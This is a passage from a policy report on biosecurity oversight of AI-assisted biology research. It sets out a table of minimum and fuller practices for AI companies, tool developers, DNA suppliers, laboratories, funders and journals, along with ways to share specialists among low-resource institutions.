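| Before publication | Principal investigator and journal | Tell the officer what the group will release, and ask whether anyone has reviewed it | The funder's specialist |

The designs resemble known enzymes and contain no sequence of concern, so none of these checks should delay the project for long. The group needs to discuss the agent's access to the cloud laboratory with the biosafety officer. She agrees that the agent can submit plates of approved ingredients but can't order more DNA. The group might spend three or four hours on security over a year, including the forms and customer accounts.

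When the biosafety officer is on leave, the neighbouring university's officer should have the same conversation with the group at the same point in the project. Otherwise, the group might assume that the supplier or cloud laboratory will catch any problem, but the supplier doesn't know what the agent may do, and the laboratory may not know where the design came from. The two universities could agree to this cover in advance and exchange a few cases each year.

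If an old tool has no risk assessment and no developer left to ask, the group should describe the tool to the officer before using it. The funder could pay for an assessment if many of its grantees use the same tool, and share the result so that universities don't have to repeat the work.

If the design tool keeps the usage records that Aveggio and colleagues propose, the group can send a summary of them with its DNA order and another to the cloud laboratory. A few lines should be enough for a polyester enzyme.

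### Minimum and fuller practices

In this table, "required" means required by NIH's current guidelines or by the US federal policies of July and November 2026. The November policy is still taking effect. State laws and other countries' rules may add duties.

| Who | Minimum practice | Fuller practice | Required or recommended, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Test for dangerous biological abilities before release, and monitor misuse | Give outside evaluators access with safeguards on and off, and report incidents | Not required by these policies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend tests, monitoring and incident reports. SecureBio recommends independent tests |
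| Academic tool developers | Write a risk assessment, and leave out dangerous virus data the project doesn't need | Control access to riskier tools, and have tools record how users made a design | Not required by these policies. NTI recommends risk assessment and managed access, and Aveggio and colleagues recommend the records |
| Model hosts | Verify users of riskier tools and keep logs | Review projects that use the riskiest tools, and share warning signs | Not required by these policies. NTI recommends the checks, and RAND recommends sharing |
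| DNA suppliers | Screen sequences and customers, and keep records | Apply the same checks to privately funded orders, and accept independent test orders | Required of certified suppliers, which federally funded buyers must use. NTI and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a requirement for all |
| Laboratories, including cloud laboratories | Assess hazards, buy from suppliers that screen, and limit what agents can do | Check whole experiments automatically and keep tamper-evident logs | Federal grantees must buy from certified suppliers and declare high-risk plans. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want biosafety rules for every laboratory |
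| Biorisk teams | Review laboratory work, and use a short form for AI projects | Review again after major changes and before publication | NIH requires review of covered laboratory work at institutions it funds. Masisi and colleagues recommend adding AI to existing reviews |
| Funders | Ask for a risk assessment when a grant involves a high-risk tool | Pay for security staff, secure hosting and outside reviewers | US agencies must follow the July policy's funding limits. Aveggio and colleagues recommend grant conditions and dedicated budgets |
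| Journals | Ask about security review, and accept managed access to sensitive material | Use reviewers with biosecurity expertise | Not required by these policies. The National Academies describe plans for voluntary standards, and Aveggio and colleagues recommend tiered access |

A small organisation should complete the practices in the minimum column before starting on the fuller one. Large AI companies have less reason to stop at the minimum, because they have the staff to do more and their models reach far more people. They could also run safety bug bounties, which pay people who privately report weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

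### What funders and journals can do

Aveggio and colleagues want funders to set grant conditions, but also to treat biosecurity as essential infrastructure and pay for its staff, computing and laboratory supplies within the main budget. A condition without money might just move the problem to an academic group that can't meet it.

A funder could set aside 1% of 40 grants worth $500,000 each. The resulting $200,000 might pay for a shared specialist and some legal advice, which would probably do more for security than giving each group $5,000 to find its own expert.

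Aveggio and colleagues suggest four tests for funders choosing which projects to support. A project should solve a problem that scientists already have, include security from the start, restrict only the riskier parts, and involve both scientists and security specialists. Their proposed standard for usage records does well on these tests because it serves science as well as security.

Aveggio and colleagues' proposal to test biological AI tools regularly is harder to carry out safely. Scientists would benefit from knowing which tools work best, but a detailed ranking of dangerous abilities would also help someone choose a tool to misuse. Aveggio and colleagues would publish general performance results and share sensitive ones only with vetted people. A funder should decide who gets that access before paying for the tests.

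These proposals are plausible, but they are not backed by trials showing that they reduce misuse. Aveggio and Guerra also worked on the RAND strategy, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent support.

A Lawfare podcast on biological data rules discusses enforcing them through NIH grant conditions, alongside a proposed mandatory federal system. It also says that most data in the higher risk tiers comes from the United States. Grant conditions could therefore cover a lot of sensitive research, though NIH would have little influence over a privately funded company that receives no NIH money.

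Journals act late in the research process, but scientists plan for their requirements. If a journal's instructions require certain papers to describe a security review, a research group can arrange one before starting work. Journals should give the same instructions to authors who post preprints. They have at least one example to learn from, since Microsoft Research lists a modified approach to peer review among the results of its DNA screening study.

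### Organisations with few resources

Masisi and colleagues want African institutions to cover AI in their existing biosafety and research reviews. Their other priorities include training key staff, setting basic expectations for DNA screening and making oversight proportionate to risk. Starting with existing committees makes sense where trained inspectors are scarce, because a new body would compete for the same people.

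Existing organisations would need new responsibilities. According to Masisi and colleagues, the African Society for Laboratory Medicine's framework covers physical laboratories but not synthetic biology run through the cloud, and the African Union development agency's AI roadmap has no biosecurity guidance on screening sequences. National AI strategies in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya concentrate on software and economic development. These findings come from selected policy documents, so individual laboratories may be doing more than this.

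Sharing specialists would help. Suppose that ten universities each have 30 AI-assisted biology projects a year, and one project in ten needs three hours from a computational expert:

10 × 30 × 0.1 × 3 = 90 hours a year

One part-time expert could cover all ten universities, and a trained biosafety officer at each could handle the ordinary cases. The African Union and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention could support them with the regional guidance that Masisi and colleagues propose, including model policies and common incident-reporting forms.

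Foreign companies whose platforms many African laboratories use should carry some of the duties. If a university in Botswana uses an AI agent hosted in the United States, the host should let the university limit the agent's permissions and see the logs for its own accounts at no extra charge. DNA suppliers should also explain what evidence they accept from scientists without a well-known employer.

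Masisi and colleagues suggest adapting rules such as the European Union's AI Act to treat AI systems for biological design as high-risk, with documentation and assessment required before deployment. Applying this to every design tool could work against proportionate oversight, because a student working on a polyester enzyme would face the same strict rules as a team working on dangerous viruses. A short first assessment could exempt the enzyme project from the stricter process and leave the shared expert more time for the virus team.
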